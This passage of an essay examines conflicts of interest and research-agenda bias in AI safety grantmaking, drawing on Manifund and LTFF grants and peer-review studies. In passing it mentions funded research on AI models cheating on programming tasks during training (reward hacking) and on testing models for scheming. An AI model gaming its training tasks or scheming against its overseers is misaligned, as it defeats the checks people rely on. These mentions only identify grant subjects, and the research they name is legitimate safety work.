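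Another objection to recusal was that it would waste what a manager knew about an applicant. Jonas Vollmer thought little would be lost, because a manager who withdrew could still tell the others about the applicant. The others would also have to investigate more thoroughly, which Habryka seemed to want anyway. Habryka answered that people who withdraw tend to stop arguing for a grant, so the grant often isn't made. The fund's part-time managers could together spend at most an hour on each grant, which he thought was too little to learn what a colleague knew.

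That answer relies on his own experience of a few groups. The time limit is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because an hour each from five managers adds up to five hours of work. One of them could question the conflicted manager, read the proposal and call two referees in less than five hours.

Finally, he thought recusal could hide who had made the decision. If the other managers take the conflicted manager's word, their votes show how much they trust that manager, and a donor may wrongly think several people judged the project independently. Larks agreed that this would be bad but drew the opposite conclusion. A US Supreme Court justice who withdraws from a case doesn't join the discussion or vote. If a conflicted manager effectively decides anyway, the policy achieves nothing, so other managers should research the application themselves.

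Habryka added that recusal would punish applicants for working closely with grantmakers. Without recusal, though, applicants have a reason to befriend grantmakers, which can be just as harmful.

He preferred to let the conflicted manager vote, but with less weight and after collecting more references. Colleagues could veto a grant that seemed to result from the conflict. Vollmer considered a veto fragile because it works only if colleagues pay attention.

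Whether recusal improves decisions depends on how biased the conflicted person is and how little everyone else knows. Suppose a mentor knows exactly how good her former fellows' projects are on a 10-point scale, but adds one point because she likes the fellows, and funds anything she scores at 7 or more. She will wrongly fund projects that deserve between 6 and 7, but the loss is small because they are only slightly below the standard. If she withdraws, a colleague who knows nothing about the fellows may rate all their projects near an average of 4 and reject even those that deserve a 9. If she adds four points, however, she will fund projects that deserve a 3, and the colleague will probably do less damage.

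Disclosure helps most when colleagues can estimate the bias. If they know a mentor scores her own fellows about a point too high, they can correct for it by requiring those applications to score an 8 instead of a 7. A donor who learns of the tie after the grant is paid can't correct that grant, but can stop trusting the mentor with the next one.

Another commenter, Hamish Hobbs, suggested a compromise based on how the Australian public service handles conflicts of interest. Managers would report any tie that a reasonable outsider might think had influenced them. Someone else in the organisation would then choose recusal, disclosure, a second opinion or no action, often in a single exchange of emails, and keep a private record. Habryka had proposed a small supervisory board but worried that its members would have even less time than the managers. Hobbs's version needs only one reviewer, and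 the conflicted manager no longer decides how serious the conflict is.

### What happened when panel members stepped aside

Evidence from Swedish medicine suggests that recusal alone doesn't remove the advantage of knowing someone on a panel. *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) studied 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council. Wennerås and Wold had to go to court to get the reviewers' scores, which rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4. They then checked whether publication records could explain the scores.

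Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher than applicants of the same sex with similar records. An applicant without a tie would have needed roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* to make up the difference. Women faced a disadvantage of about the same size.

The council didn't let committee members score applicants they had ties to, so the higher scores came from their colleagues. The colleagues may have been doing each other favours, or they may have heard good things about the applicants. Committee members' groups may also have attracted better young scientists, in ways that publication counts don't capture. The study can't separate these explanations, and its estimate is imprecise because only a minority of the applicants had ties.

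In *Persistent Nepotism in Peer-Review* (2008), Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis on about 280 Swedish medical applications from 2004. Women scored about 10% higher than men with comparable records, so the bias against women had apparently reversed within a decade. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15%.

These results support Larks's demand for complete separation. Judges who work with the person who stepped aside know whose student they are judging. A reviewer from outside the fund would be more independent, and in alignment research that probably means someone in another city who works on a related problem.

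Personal ties can also help applicants without anyone making a biased decision. The US National Science Foundation borrows scientists from universities for a year or more to help run its grant programs, and doesn't let these "rotators" handle applications from their own universities. *Learning by Seconding* (Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, 2019) compared rotators' university colleagues with similar scientists elsewhere. The colleagues raised more research money after the rotators returned. The most likely reason is that the rotators passed on what they had learned about writing successful applications.

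Colleagues of a researcher-grantmaker probably gain a similar advantage, since they hear in casual conversation what funders are looking for. A funder can reduce this advantage by publishing what it wants and why it turns projects down, but recusal does not reduce it.

### Mentors who pay their own fellows

Now that the LTFF has closed, its policy no longer governs any grants. The formal rules at the SFF and Lightcone Commons are less clear, but both leave the final choice to donors. An evaluator who discloses a tie early enough therefore gives the donor a chance to discount the advice. A Manifund regrantor with a conflict has no colleague who could take over the decision. In practice, regrantors disclose their conflicts in public comments that range from a sentence to several paragraphs.

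Neel Nanda has made at least two such grants to people he was mentoring. In May 2026 he gave $19,200 to two of his MATS fellows for two months' work each, when the program wasn't paying them. The money was for a paper on subliminal learning, in which one AI model picks up a trait from another by training on text that seems unrelated to it. For example, a model can pick up a preference for owls from a model that has been told to like them, even if the training text never mentions owls.

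On the Manifund page for *MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning*, Nanda called funding the project an "obvious conflict of interest" because he had supervised the paper. He wasn't too worried, since he made no money from it and sets a noticeably higher bar for mentoring people than for funding them. The resulting paper appears to be *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which traces subliminal learning to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Nanda is its last author.

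Two months earlier, Nanda had given $7,900 to Aria Wong, who was comparing ways to stop models from cheating on programming tasks during training. The money covered computing costs from before she had access to her MATS budget. According to *Steering RL Training* (2025), Nanda was one of the project's two advisers. In Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, he described this conflict of interest as mild and defended the grant in the same way.

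His defence is reasonable but limited. At $1,000 an hour, eight hours of a mentor's advice cost more than Wong's $7,900 grant. If Nanda thought her project deserved his time, he would presumably have thought it deserved the grant, whoever funded it.

But he chose the fellows before they had done the work, and by the time he made the grants he had a stake in the results. People find it hard to admit that a project they have spent months on has gone badly. An author also benefits from a paper without being paid for it. A high bar for mentoring shows that the fellows were good, but another applicant might still have used the money better.

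Both grants paid at least partly for work that the fellows had already done, so Nanda could judge results instead of a plan. Other people could check the results too, and one researcher commented on the page for Wong's grant that he uses her code and that it replicates. But paying afterwards can't have made the work happen unless the fellows expected the money. If they did, fellows whose mentor has a grant budget can take on more expensive experiments than equally good fellows whose mentor doesn't.

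Nanda has funded another mentor's fellows on similar terms at least once, which is relevant to whether he favours his own. In 2024 he gave $16,047 for computing to four MATS fellows who were developing a way to confine a skill to one part of a neural network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues wrote the paper on this method with their mentor, Alexander Turner, and Cloud later told Manifund that the money had been critical for some of the paper's main results.

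Nanda's two grants to his own fellows total $27,100, about 6% of what he gave in Manifund's 2025 cycle. Even if he overrated both projects, most of his budget went to other people.

Grantmakers other than Nanda could fund his mentees. In July 2023, a separate team gave Arthur Conmy $52,000 for six months of interpretability research with Nanda. The grant's page, *Arthur Conmy*, cites Conmy's earlier papers and Nanda's success with another junior researcher. The team used Nanda's record as a mentor without giving him a vote. Three years later, Conmy and Nanda were both coauthors on the subliminal learning paper, so a decision about Conmy's funding would now involve a longer and closer relationship.

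But a separate decision takes time, and Wong's computing bill was probably too small to interest most funders. Swapping requests between mentors would work well for grants of this size. Nanda could send his fellows' requests to another regrantor who understands the work, such as Ethan Perez, and consider requests from Perez's fellows in return. They would have to be willing to turn down requests from each other's fellows, or they would only be trading favours.

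Manifund encourages regrantors to fund people they have mentored. In its announcement for 2025, it found Evan Hubinger's grant to the MATS program less exciting than his grants to his own MATS mentees, who had less money and were less visible to other funders. Hubinger also had a tie to the program, as a mentor, but his ties to the mentees were closer. Manifund was still right that the grants to mentees could add more, because other funders already knew about MATS.

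### Ryan Kidd's disclosures

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has written some of the most detailed disclosures on Manifund. When he gave $15,000 to Catalyze Impact, which planned to help people start AI safety organisations, he said that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and that one of its founders had been a MATS fellow. Catalyze also hoped to use an office he had cofounded, and he sat on the office's board. He added that funders may judge MATS by what its alumni achieve, which gave him a professional reason to want Catalyze to succeed.

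A few months earlier, Kidd had given $20,000 to the Timaeus team and written that he didn't consider Jesse Hoogland's time as a MATS fellow a conflict of interest. His reasoning about Catalyze applies just as well to Timaeus, because MATS could count Timaeus among its alumni's achievements too. Even a grantmaker who discloses a great deal can treat the same kind of tie differently from one grant to the next, which is a good reason to let someone else decide what counts as a conflict of interest.

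The next table shows what the two draft policies from 2020 would have required if these regrantors had been LTFF managers.

| Grant | Tie | Amount | Requirement under the 2020 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda to two fellows, subliminal learning | Supervised the paper | $19,200 | Disclosure |
| Nanda to Aria Wong | Advised the project | $7,900 | Disclosure |
| Kidd to Catalyze Impact | Sat on its advisory board | $15,000 | Recusal |
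| Kidd to an Australian training course | Advised the organisation behind it | $14,901 | Probably recusal |
| Kidd to the Timaeus team | Ran the program its leader had attended | $20,000 | None, unless they had worked together closely |

The drafts would have been strictest about Kidd's unpaid advisory roles, though Nanda was probably more involved in his fellows' papers than Kidd was in Catalyze. The Australian grant also shows how recusal could exclude a grantmaker with relevant knowledge. Kidd paid for the whole course because he thought he knew Australia's researchers better than other funders did. The conferences and contacts that gave him this knowledge also created the conflict.

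Kidd has tried other safeguards. He once funded part of a study of how much good AI safety organisations do, though he heads one and advises others. He left the rest of the funding to other donors, partly to reduce his conflict of interest, and asked the researcher to put the key results in a public database where readers could spot discrepancies.

Publishing the data is probably the better safeguard, because anyone can use it to check the conclusions. Paying only part of the cost helps if the other donors make up their own minds. When they give because a well-known regrantor has already given, as happened with Timaeus, his judgement still decides the outcome.

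Other disclosures are brief. Manifund publishes comments beside grant amounts, and in a comment on her $50,000 grant to Lightcone Infrastructure, Lauren Mangla mentioned that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. She did not say there how much she or her employer stood to gain.

Manifund could fairly easily adopt Hobbs's proposal. Its staff already approve projects on the site, so they could ask for a second opinion whenever a regrantor has supervised, advised or worked with the applicant. A second opinion on a $2,000 travel grant would take more time than the money is worth. A threshold of about $10,000 would cover Nanda's larger grant and all three of Kidd's in the table, and let small payments go through quickly.

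### AI company staff and the groups that test their employers

Three regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research in 2023, and two of them, Tristan Hume and Evan Hubinger, worked at Anthropic. Apollo tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, including scheming, and has since tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, according to Manifund.

A conflict of interest can send money to the wrong project, and here it could also affect the recipient's later work. An evaluator might go easier on a company whose staff helped it get started, or the staff might prefer evaluators they expect to be lenient. Even if neither happens, a critic can use the grant to cast doubt on a favourable report. There is no evidence that the grant changed how Apollo tested Anthropic's models. The money came from Manifund's donors, not Anthropic, and was about 14% of the roughly $2.3 million Apollo had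 raised by then.

The two Anthropic employees were also well placed to judge the team. Hume wrote that Apollo's cofounder, Marius Hobbhahn, had done interpretability research at MATS that helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. Few people outside the large AI companies could have assessed a new evaluation group as well in 2023, and barring company employees from grantmaking would have excluded many of those who could.

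The LTFF's two draft policies covered a manager's employer and organisations that competed with a manager's projects, but did not specifically address groups that would examine the employer's products. The omission mattered less in 2020, when AI companies rarely invited outsiders to test a model before release.

Apollo probably depends more on the companies than on a few of their employees, because it needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models. If a company disliked a report, it could stop inviting Apollo to test its models, which would hurt Apollo more than losing a grant. Rules for regrantors can't solve that problem, but they can keep grants from making it worse.

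Employees' conflicts of interest may soon grow if they put their own money into their regranting budgets, as Manifund now wants. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that wealth from these companies is already flowing back into organisations linked to effective altruism, and likens this to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. If an employee owns $5 million of company shares and a damaging safety report lowers the share price by 1%, the employee loses $50,000, as much as a large regrant. That employee shouldn't decide whether to fund the group writing the report.

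The risk is smaller when employees of competing companies give similar amounts. In March 2026, Perez of Anthropic and Nanda of Google DeepMind each gave $10,000 to Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, as did two regrantors from outside the companies. If Transluce published something that embarrassed one company, it would still have three other supporters.

Company employees can also advise grantmakers instead of making grants themselves. Hume could have given a full-time grantmaker his opinion of Hobbhahn's research, and the grantmaker could have weighed it knowing where Hume worked. This would have been slower, but Apollo already had other funders and could probably have waited. A new evaluator with no other funder may not be able to wait. In that case, a small grant with a clear disclosure is better than no grant, provided that someone else pays for most of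 the evaluator's work once it starts testing the grantmaker's employer.

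## Funding one's own research agenda

Agenda bias means overrating work because it shares one's assumptions about which problems matter and which methods will solve them. For example, a grantmaker who believes interpretability is the best hope of making AI safe may overrate an interpretability proposal from a stranger. Rules about friends, employers and collaborators don't cover this bias because it doesn't require a personal tie.

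### Confidence and bias

Funding a lot of interpretability doesn't by itself make Anna biased. She chose to work on interpretability because she thought it was the most useful work she could do. If she was right, much of her money should go to it.

The share of grants that go to a researcher's own agenda is therefore poor evidence of bias. A better test is to compare the weakest projects Anna funded in each area. If she is fair, her weakest interpretability grants should be about as good as her weakest grants elsewhere, because all of them only just met the same standard. If they are consistently worse, she has used a lower standard for her own field. Most regrantors can't be tested this way, because they have made too few grants and lack a good measure of results.

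Honest researchers may still overrate their own agenda because of how people choose what to work on. Suppose ten equally able researchers each estimate the value of a new agenda, and only the most optimistic one takes it up. Even if the ten are right on average, that researcher will typically overrate it by about one and a half times the usual size of their errors. Failed experiments may later correct the mistake, but by then the researcher has skills, papers and a reputation that would lose value if the agenda turned out to be a dead end.

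### Reviewers who cite the applicant

Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied how reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) treat work close to their own. The NIH is a good place to look for agenda bias because it bars reviewers from discussing or voting on applications from their coauthors, colleagues and former students. This rule removes most personal ties but leaves intellectual ones. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

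These details come from Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, which covers 93,558 applications. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness to reviewers with quality. To separate the two, Li used the difference between permanent and temporary members of NIH committees. Permanent members serve four years and do most of the initial assessments, while temporary members come in when needed. Both groups have similar publication records, but permanent members have more influence. Li compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, and checked whether applicants did better when more of those reviewers were permanent.

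Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research before they apply, and many publish it even if the NIH turns them down. She therefore counted citations to papers on the same topic as each application that came out within a year of the review, too early for the grant to have funded them.

An applicant's chance of funding, which averaged 21.4%, rose by 0.7 percentage points when one more of the reviewers who had cited them was a permanent member. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this increase to bias, as much as an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation in quality.

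But committees were also better at recognising good work when a permanent member had cited the applicant. For every 100 extra citations that the research later earned, the chance of funding rose by 1.09 percentage points in these cases, compared with 0.67 points otherwise. Having a knowledgeable reviewer could therefore hurt a weak applicant's chances.

Overall, the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. If committees had ignored these intellectual ties, the research they funded would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The published paper concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

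Li measures quality by citations, which mostly come from people in the same field. If a whole field is pursuing a bad idea, its members will still cite each other, and a reviewer who favours the field will seem to have chosen well. The study shows that experts can identify good work within their area, but it can't show whether the area deserved funding, and this limit matters a great deal for alignment.

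It also leaves out the effect on people who expect to be turned down. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, by Jessica Love, Li asks whether a researcher who knows that a funder is biased against her field will put as much effort into her research or her application. In alignment, a student who thinks every grantmaker favours experiments on current models may never try theoretical work.

### Experts who mark their own field down

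*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite of favouritism in an experiment at an American medical school. The team took over the first stage of a real grant competition for research on diseases of the hormone system, and recruited 142 of the school's researchers, from inside and outside the field, to evaluate the 150 proposals. Each evaluator scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them.

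Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator's work was to each proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the evaluator's papers. The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones, a large difference given that scores typically varied by 2.6 points. The effect was steady across the whole range of closeness and appeared in nearly all evaluators, so they doubted that it came from a few people deliberately marking down their rivals. They think experts notice more problems, while a proposal's merits are easier for everyone to see.

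Other evidence points in both directions:

- Joshua Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, reports on a 2016 study by Stephen Gallo and colleagues in which the harshest criticism often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), a proposal therefore has an advantage if none of its reviewers is an expert on it.
- In *Community review*, a study of grant rounds for open science projects, scores rose very slightly with reviewers' own ratings of their expertise. But 65% of the reviewers were also competing for the money, and they gave significantly lower scores than the others. Some of the harshness that people attribute to expertise may really be rivalry.
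- *Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations* (2026), which examines a Norwegian competition for AI research centres, summarises earlier evidence that committees give lower ratings to topics and methods outside their core expertise.
- Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, analysed 37,073 applications to the European Research Council. Reviewers gave higher scores to applicants who shared their country of work or citizenship, and shared tastes or better information probably don't explain it. A regrantor who seems to favour an agenda may really favour people with a similar background.

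Li's result and the medical school's can both be right, partly because the two studies measure closeness differently. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has usually found the work useful, but one who shares keywords with a proposal may think its method is hopeless. Two alignment researchers who both study scheming would share most of their keywords, even if one considers the other's experiments meaningless.

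The settings also differed. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in a meeting, where someone who liked a project could argue for it. The medical school's evaluators worked alone and anonymously. Manifund regrantors are more like the NIH reviewers because they see applicants' names and usually approach projects they already like. They can also ignore work in their own area that they consider bad, so their harsh judgments mostly go unrecorded.

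### A model with two areas

A simple model shows when agenda bias does serious harm. Suppose Anna can fund a tenth of the applications she receives. Half are about interpretability and half are about another area, and project quality in each area has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Anna's errors in judging quality have a standard deviation of 0.5 in interpretability and 1.5 in the other area.

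Anna knows her impressions are unreliable, so she discounts them. In interpretability, she moves her estimate 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 80%, of the way from the average to her first impression. In the other area, she moves it only 1/(1 + 1.5²), or 31%, of the way.

To fund the best tenth, Anna has to accept every project she estimates at 0.92 or more. An interpretability project reaches that estimate if it looks 1.15 better than average, but a project in the other area has to look 3.0 better. About 76% of her grants therefore go to interpretability, even though she is completely fair. Li notes the same effect at the NIH, where better information alone can raise more applications from a reviewer's own area above the funding cutoff.

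Now suppose Anna adds 0.3 to every estimate in interpretability. This is close to the quarter of a standard deviation that Li found. But Li measured the effect of one influential member on a committee of about 30, and a regrantor who decides alone could easily have a larger bias.

The table compares Anna with a fair generalist whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 in both areas. The next few paragraphs explain the last column.

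| Who decides | Grants to interpretability | Average quality | Shortfall at which the generalist does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, marking interpretability down by 0.3 | 58% | 1.30 | 4.0 |
| Anna, unbiased | 76% | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| Anna, overrating interpretability by 0.3 | 89% | 1.31 | 0.86 |
| Anna, funding only interpretability | 100% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Generalist | 50% | 0.97 | |

The first row shows another way to reconcile the two studies. An expert can judge their own field more harshly, as happened at the medical school, and still give it most of the money because they are more certain about its best projects.

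Overrating interpretability hardly reduces the average quality of Anna's grants, because the projects she wrongly adds are only slightly worse than the ones they replace. Even if she funds only interpretability, she does much better than the generalist, who often can't tell a good project from a bad one.

All this assumes that interpretability is worth as much as the other area. Suppose every interpretability project is really worth some amount *d* less than people think, perhaps because the methods won't work on more powerful AI systems. If neither Anna nor the generalist has noticed, the average value of their grants is:

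- biased Anna: 1.31 − 0.89*d*
- generalist: 0.97 − 0.50*d*

Anna loses more because she has put more money into interpretability. She does worse than the generalist once *d* passes about 0.86, which is the shortfall in the table. An agenda that far below expectations would be in serious trouble, since its average project would be worse than about 80% of the projects in the other area. If the generalist has allowed for the shortfall, this happens at a little under 0.6.

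Some alignment researchers think whole agendas are useless for controlling systems more capable than people, which would make even the best project in them worth very little. Anna is skilled at telling good interpretability projects from bad ones, but that skill wouldn't keep her from funding interpretability if the whole agenda were useless in this way. Her experience might, if she is among the first to see the methods fail and is willing to admit it.

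The model exaggerates the share of Anna's applications that come from her own agenda. Alignment has many agendas, so hers is unlikely to supply half of the applications. If it is one of ten areas of equal size, a fair expert gives it about 20% of the grants, and an expert who overrates it by 0.3 gives it about 29%.

### What regrantors do with their own fields

Neel Nanda's grants show little sign of a preference for interpretability. Judging by the titles Manifund lists for the 2025 cycle, three of his 22 grants were clearly for interpretability. Two supported software libraries, including TransformerLens, which he originally created, and the third funded a workshop. Together they came to about $22,000, or 5% of the money he granted. Including five more grants that might count, such as the one for subliminal learning, would bring the share to about 13%.

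Nearly half of his money went to Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Ethan Perez gave it $100,000 of his $110,000 and wrote that its work had been one of the biggest influences on his own safety research. By Li's measure, he was a close reviewer. He probably understood the work better than most grantmakers would, but he was probably also inclined to like it.

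These figures show that researchers with a strong agenda don't always spend their budgets on it. They don't prove that either grantmaker was unbiased. Interpretability may already have had plenty of money from other funders, so a fair grantmaker might have given it even less.

### The WMDP benchmark

Dan Hendrycks made a grant much closer to his own work. In January 2024 he gave $190,000 of his Manifund budget to a project that Manifund describes as the work of a PhD student and an undergraduate. They used it to pay consultants to write questions for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biological, chemical and computer security. Researchers use it to test "unlearning", which means removing such knowledge from an AI model while keeping its other abilities.

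Hendrycks was involved in the research himself. He is the last author of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a place that machine-learning papers usually give to a senior researcher. The first author, Nathaniel Li, marks Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang together at the end of the author list, apparently as joint senior authors. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, says in its own *The WMDP Benchmark* that it brought together the group that built the benchmark, in collaboration with the company Scale AI.

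The grant therefore combined agenda bias with an ordinary conflict of interest, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Hendrycks could judge the project unusually well because he was helping to lead it. For the same reason, donors could have guessed that he would favor it, so they learned little from his decision to fund it. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, and his grant was large enough to pay for most of them.

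Manifund calls the WMDP benchmark the standard test of hazardous knowledge in unlearning research, and counts the grant among its best. In the model's terms, this is evidence that Hendrycks chose a good project within his area, but much weaker evidence that the area itself is valuable. If people with access to an AI model could easily teach it the dangerous knowledge again, unlearning would be worth less than its supporters think, but researchers might still use WMDP.

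Interest from regrantors who work outside a research area is more informative than interest from those whose own agenda it is. In December 2025, three other regrantors gave about $29,000 to a project on isolating knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons inside language models. None of them works mainly on unlearning, and one is a former hedge fund manager. They had no papers of their own to protect, though the attention WMDP had already received may have influenced them.

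A donor could have asked for the same kind of check in 2024. If someone who doubted unlearning had agreed that a good test of it was worth $190,000, perhaps to find out whether it worked, the grant would have depended much less on Hendrycks's own assumptions.

### Becker's rule

Joel Becker tried to avoid agenda bias. When he became a regrantor in 2023, he decided not to get too excited about a grant if judging it depended heavily on preferring one AI safety agenda to another. He thought he had no serious expertise in any particular area, and wanted to back promising people instead. He left some projects he liked, including Lawrence Chan's, to grantmakers with more expertise, who could judge them more easily. They later funded all of those projects.

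The rule was easy for Becker to follow, because he didn't have an agenda and other people could judge the projects he passed over. It would be much harder for a specialist. Evan Hubinger's grant to Timaeus depended on his view that developmental interpretability was worth trying, so a strict version of the rule would have excluded Manifund's best-known success. It would also have excluded WMDP.

Becker's grants changed after he joined METR. In the 2025 cycle he gave $72,000 to AI Digest, which makes demonstrations of what AI systems can do. He explained that his work had made him excited about testing AI systems outside ordinary benchmarks. He gave another $41,000 to a project on measuring AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Together these grants came to about a third of what he gave. This may well have been good judgement, since he now knew more about measuring AI, but his earlier rule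 had warned against this kind of reasoning.

A narrower rule would suit researchers better. They would use their own expertise to choose between projects within their agenda, but get someone else's opinion before deciding how much funding the agenda deserves. In the model, adding 0.3 to every interpretability project doesn't change their order. The bias does harm only when Anna compares them with projects in another area, or when she funds weak ones to use up her budget.

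Having only outsiders judge each agenda would go too far. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's account of research funding, warns that strict conflict rules in specialised fields can leave panels with reviewers who don't really understand the proposals. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) estimates that excluding closely linked reviewers at the NIH would reduce the average quality of funded research by around 3%. The loss could be larger in alignment, where fewer people can judge each agenda.

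### Many regrantors with different agendas

Manifund responds to agenda bias by giving money to many regrantors who disagree with each other. It doesn't mind if a regrantor is contrarian or controversial, because it wants less centralised decisions and an "intellectually diverse ecosystem". If one regrantor overrates interpretability and another overrates theory, the two together may do little harm.

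The model strongly supports giving each expert a separate budget for their own area. Suppose Anna gets half of the money and can spend it only on interpretability, while an equally knowledgeable expert gets the other half for the second area. Each funds the best tenth of the applications in their area. The average quality of funded applications is then 1.57, compared with 1.33 when Anna decides everything without bias. Neither expert has to judge unfamiliar work, and neither can move money towards their own area. If interpretability turns out to be worth less than people thought, only half of the money is at risk.

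A program that recruits ten interpretability researchers and one theorist as grantmakers has already favored interpretability over theory, even if it never looks at a proposal. Manifund says its past grants have focused more on technical safety than on policy and advocacy, and it wants to recruit more people who work in policy and advocacy.

Individual budgets also help unusual ideas get funded. Boudreau and colleagues found that the most novel proposals received clearly lower scores, even after allowing for differences in the applicants' records. Averaging many scores would keep this penalty. With separate budgets, a project needs only one regrantor to like it enough to fund it. If each of 13 regrantors has an independent 10% chance of funding a strange project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%.

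Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on building AI around separate models of the world, which no other regrantor supported. He also gave $40,000 to research on acausal interactions, in which agents who can't communicate take account of what they predict about each other. A fund that needed a majority might have rejected both. But bad projects also benefit from this system, because any one of 13 regrantors can fund a project they overrate. For most research this only wastes some money, but when a project could do harm, a second opinion is worth the delay.

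The defence works only if the regrantors make different mistakes. Suppose *n* regrantors each estimate an agenda's value, with correlation *ρ* between their errors. Together they are as reliable as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) people whose errors are independent. With 13 regrantors and a correlation of 0.5, that is 13/7, or fewer than two people. Even with a correlation of 0.2, it is fewer than four.

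Regrantors could easily make the same mistakes, since their contacts overlap and they can see each other's grants and comments. In February 2026, five of them gave Forethought a total of $365,000, about 18% of everything Manifund's regrantors gave in the 2025 cycle. If all five overrated research on long-term strategy for the same reason, their combined funding made the mistake larger, though they had different jobs and Forethought may have been an excellent choice.

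Reading other people's opinions can also make regrantors too cautious. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments with 369 evaluators, who were more likely to lower their scores after seeing harsh ones than to raise them after seeing generous ones. A critical comment from a well-known researcher could therefore deter several regrantors from funding an unfamiliar agenda. Regrantors would judge more independently if they wrote down their own views before reading anyone else's.

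Nearly the whole field shares some mistakes. If interpretability and its rivals all assume that today's models are similar enough to future ones to learn from, splitting money between them does not protect against that assumption being wrong. An agenda that nobody works on yet has no researcher to argue for it, however many regrantors there are. Someone outside the existing agendas, such as a generalist or a researcher from another field, is more likely to notice a missing one.

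## Ways to share the work with full-time grantmakers

Making a grant means finding a project, assessing it, deciding whether to fund it and following up. A Manifund regrantor does nearly all of this alone, but only parts of the work need an active alignment researcher.

Researchers hear about projects while mentoring and working with others, and a full-time grantmaker can't get the same knowledge just by working longer hours. Researchers can pass on a name in minutes. Staff can then check references and budgets, leaving only the technical questions to a researcher. Full-time staff are also better placed to make the decision, because they see more of the other projects the money could fund and have no research agenda of their own to protect. After a grant is made, they can collect progress reports and call in a researcher only when someone has to judge whether the results are sound.

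Caleb Parikh, who headed the LTFF when it closed, would probably keep researchers closer to the decision. In EA Funds' closing statement, he argued that full-time grantmakers have little contact with technical work, and that their past commitments make it hard to change direction quickly. He thought the field more urgently needs people who notice important things that others underrate, and doubted that evaluation hours were the main shortage. He also thought, though, that small grants, the LTFF's speciality, benefit greatly from dedicated staff. These views can both be right if researchers mostly supply projects and opinions, and staff do most of the rest.

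### Five arrangements

Full-time staff can ask researchers for advice, which takes less of the researchers' time than any other arrangement. Suppose a grantmaker calls Neel Nanda for half an hour about a $100,000 proposal. If his research is worth $1,000 an hour, the call takes up $500 of research time. In the earlier comparison, a researcher's better judgement made the money do 6% to 12% more good, which is $6,000 to $12,000 here. Even if half of that gain is lost because the grantmaker only partly follows his advice, the call is worth $3,000 to $6,000. If Nanda handled the whole grant and needed 12 hours, the LTFF's average, he would give up $12,000 of research for a gain of at most $12,000.

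So advice is the better use of the researcher's time unless the grantmaker ignores most of it. To make that less likely, the grantmaker could ask how confident the researcher is and whether he would spend his own budget on the project. Advice doesn't help with projects the grantmaker has never heard of.

Nominations can limit how many candidates a grantmaker has to evaluate. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Adam Gleave runs, has used them to give grants to academics and independent researchers, with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to its page *Grantmaking*, it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it doesn't have the capacity to evaluate more. It plans to invite public applications later. The page lists four grants, all to university researchers, including one to Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich for work on how superhuman AI systems fail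 and one to Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley for work on explaining such systems' decisions in games like chess and Go.

A nominator might spend two hours on a $200,000 grant. If their time is worth $1,000 an hour, that costs 1% of the grant. Someone else controls the money and can turn down a student the nominator overrated. However, nobody considers a good researcher whom no expert thought to nominate, and FAR.AI may prefer projects close to its own research. Three of the four grants are for work on attacks against AI systems or the ways those systems fail, which FAR.AI also studies.

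Guest fund managers, whom the LTFF used from 2021, give up more time. Someone who works five hours a week for three months spends 65 hours, and if 20 go on learning the job, almost a third of the time produces no decisions. The fund also has to supervise them. But it finds out who is good at grantmaking before offering anyone a permanent role, and the researcher can return to research without resigning.

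The table compares these arrangements with individual budgets and with funding rounds that use several evaluators.

| Arrangement | Research time | Use of expertise | Exposure to conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising full-time staff | About an hour per proposal | Good for assessing projects, poor for finding them | Low if staff ask about ties |
| Guest fund manager | About 65 hours in three months | Spread over many applications, some outside the guest's area | Moderate, because colleagues can take over |
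| Small individual budget | At least 60 hours a year | Best for finding projects and backing unusual ones | High, because nobody else has to agree |
| Evaluator in a funding round | 30 to 80 hours a round, often more | Good for comparing projects | Moderate, because donors can follow someone else |
| Nominating to a research organisation | An hour or two per nomination | Good for finding projects | Low for nominators, higher for the organisation |

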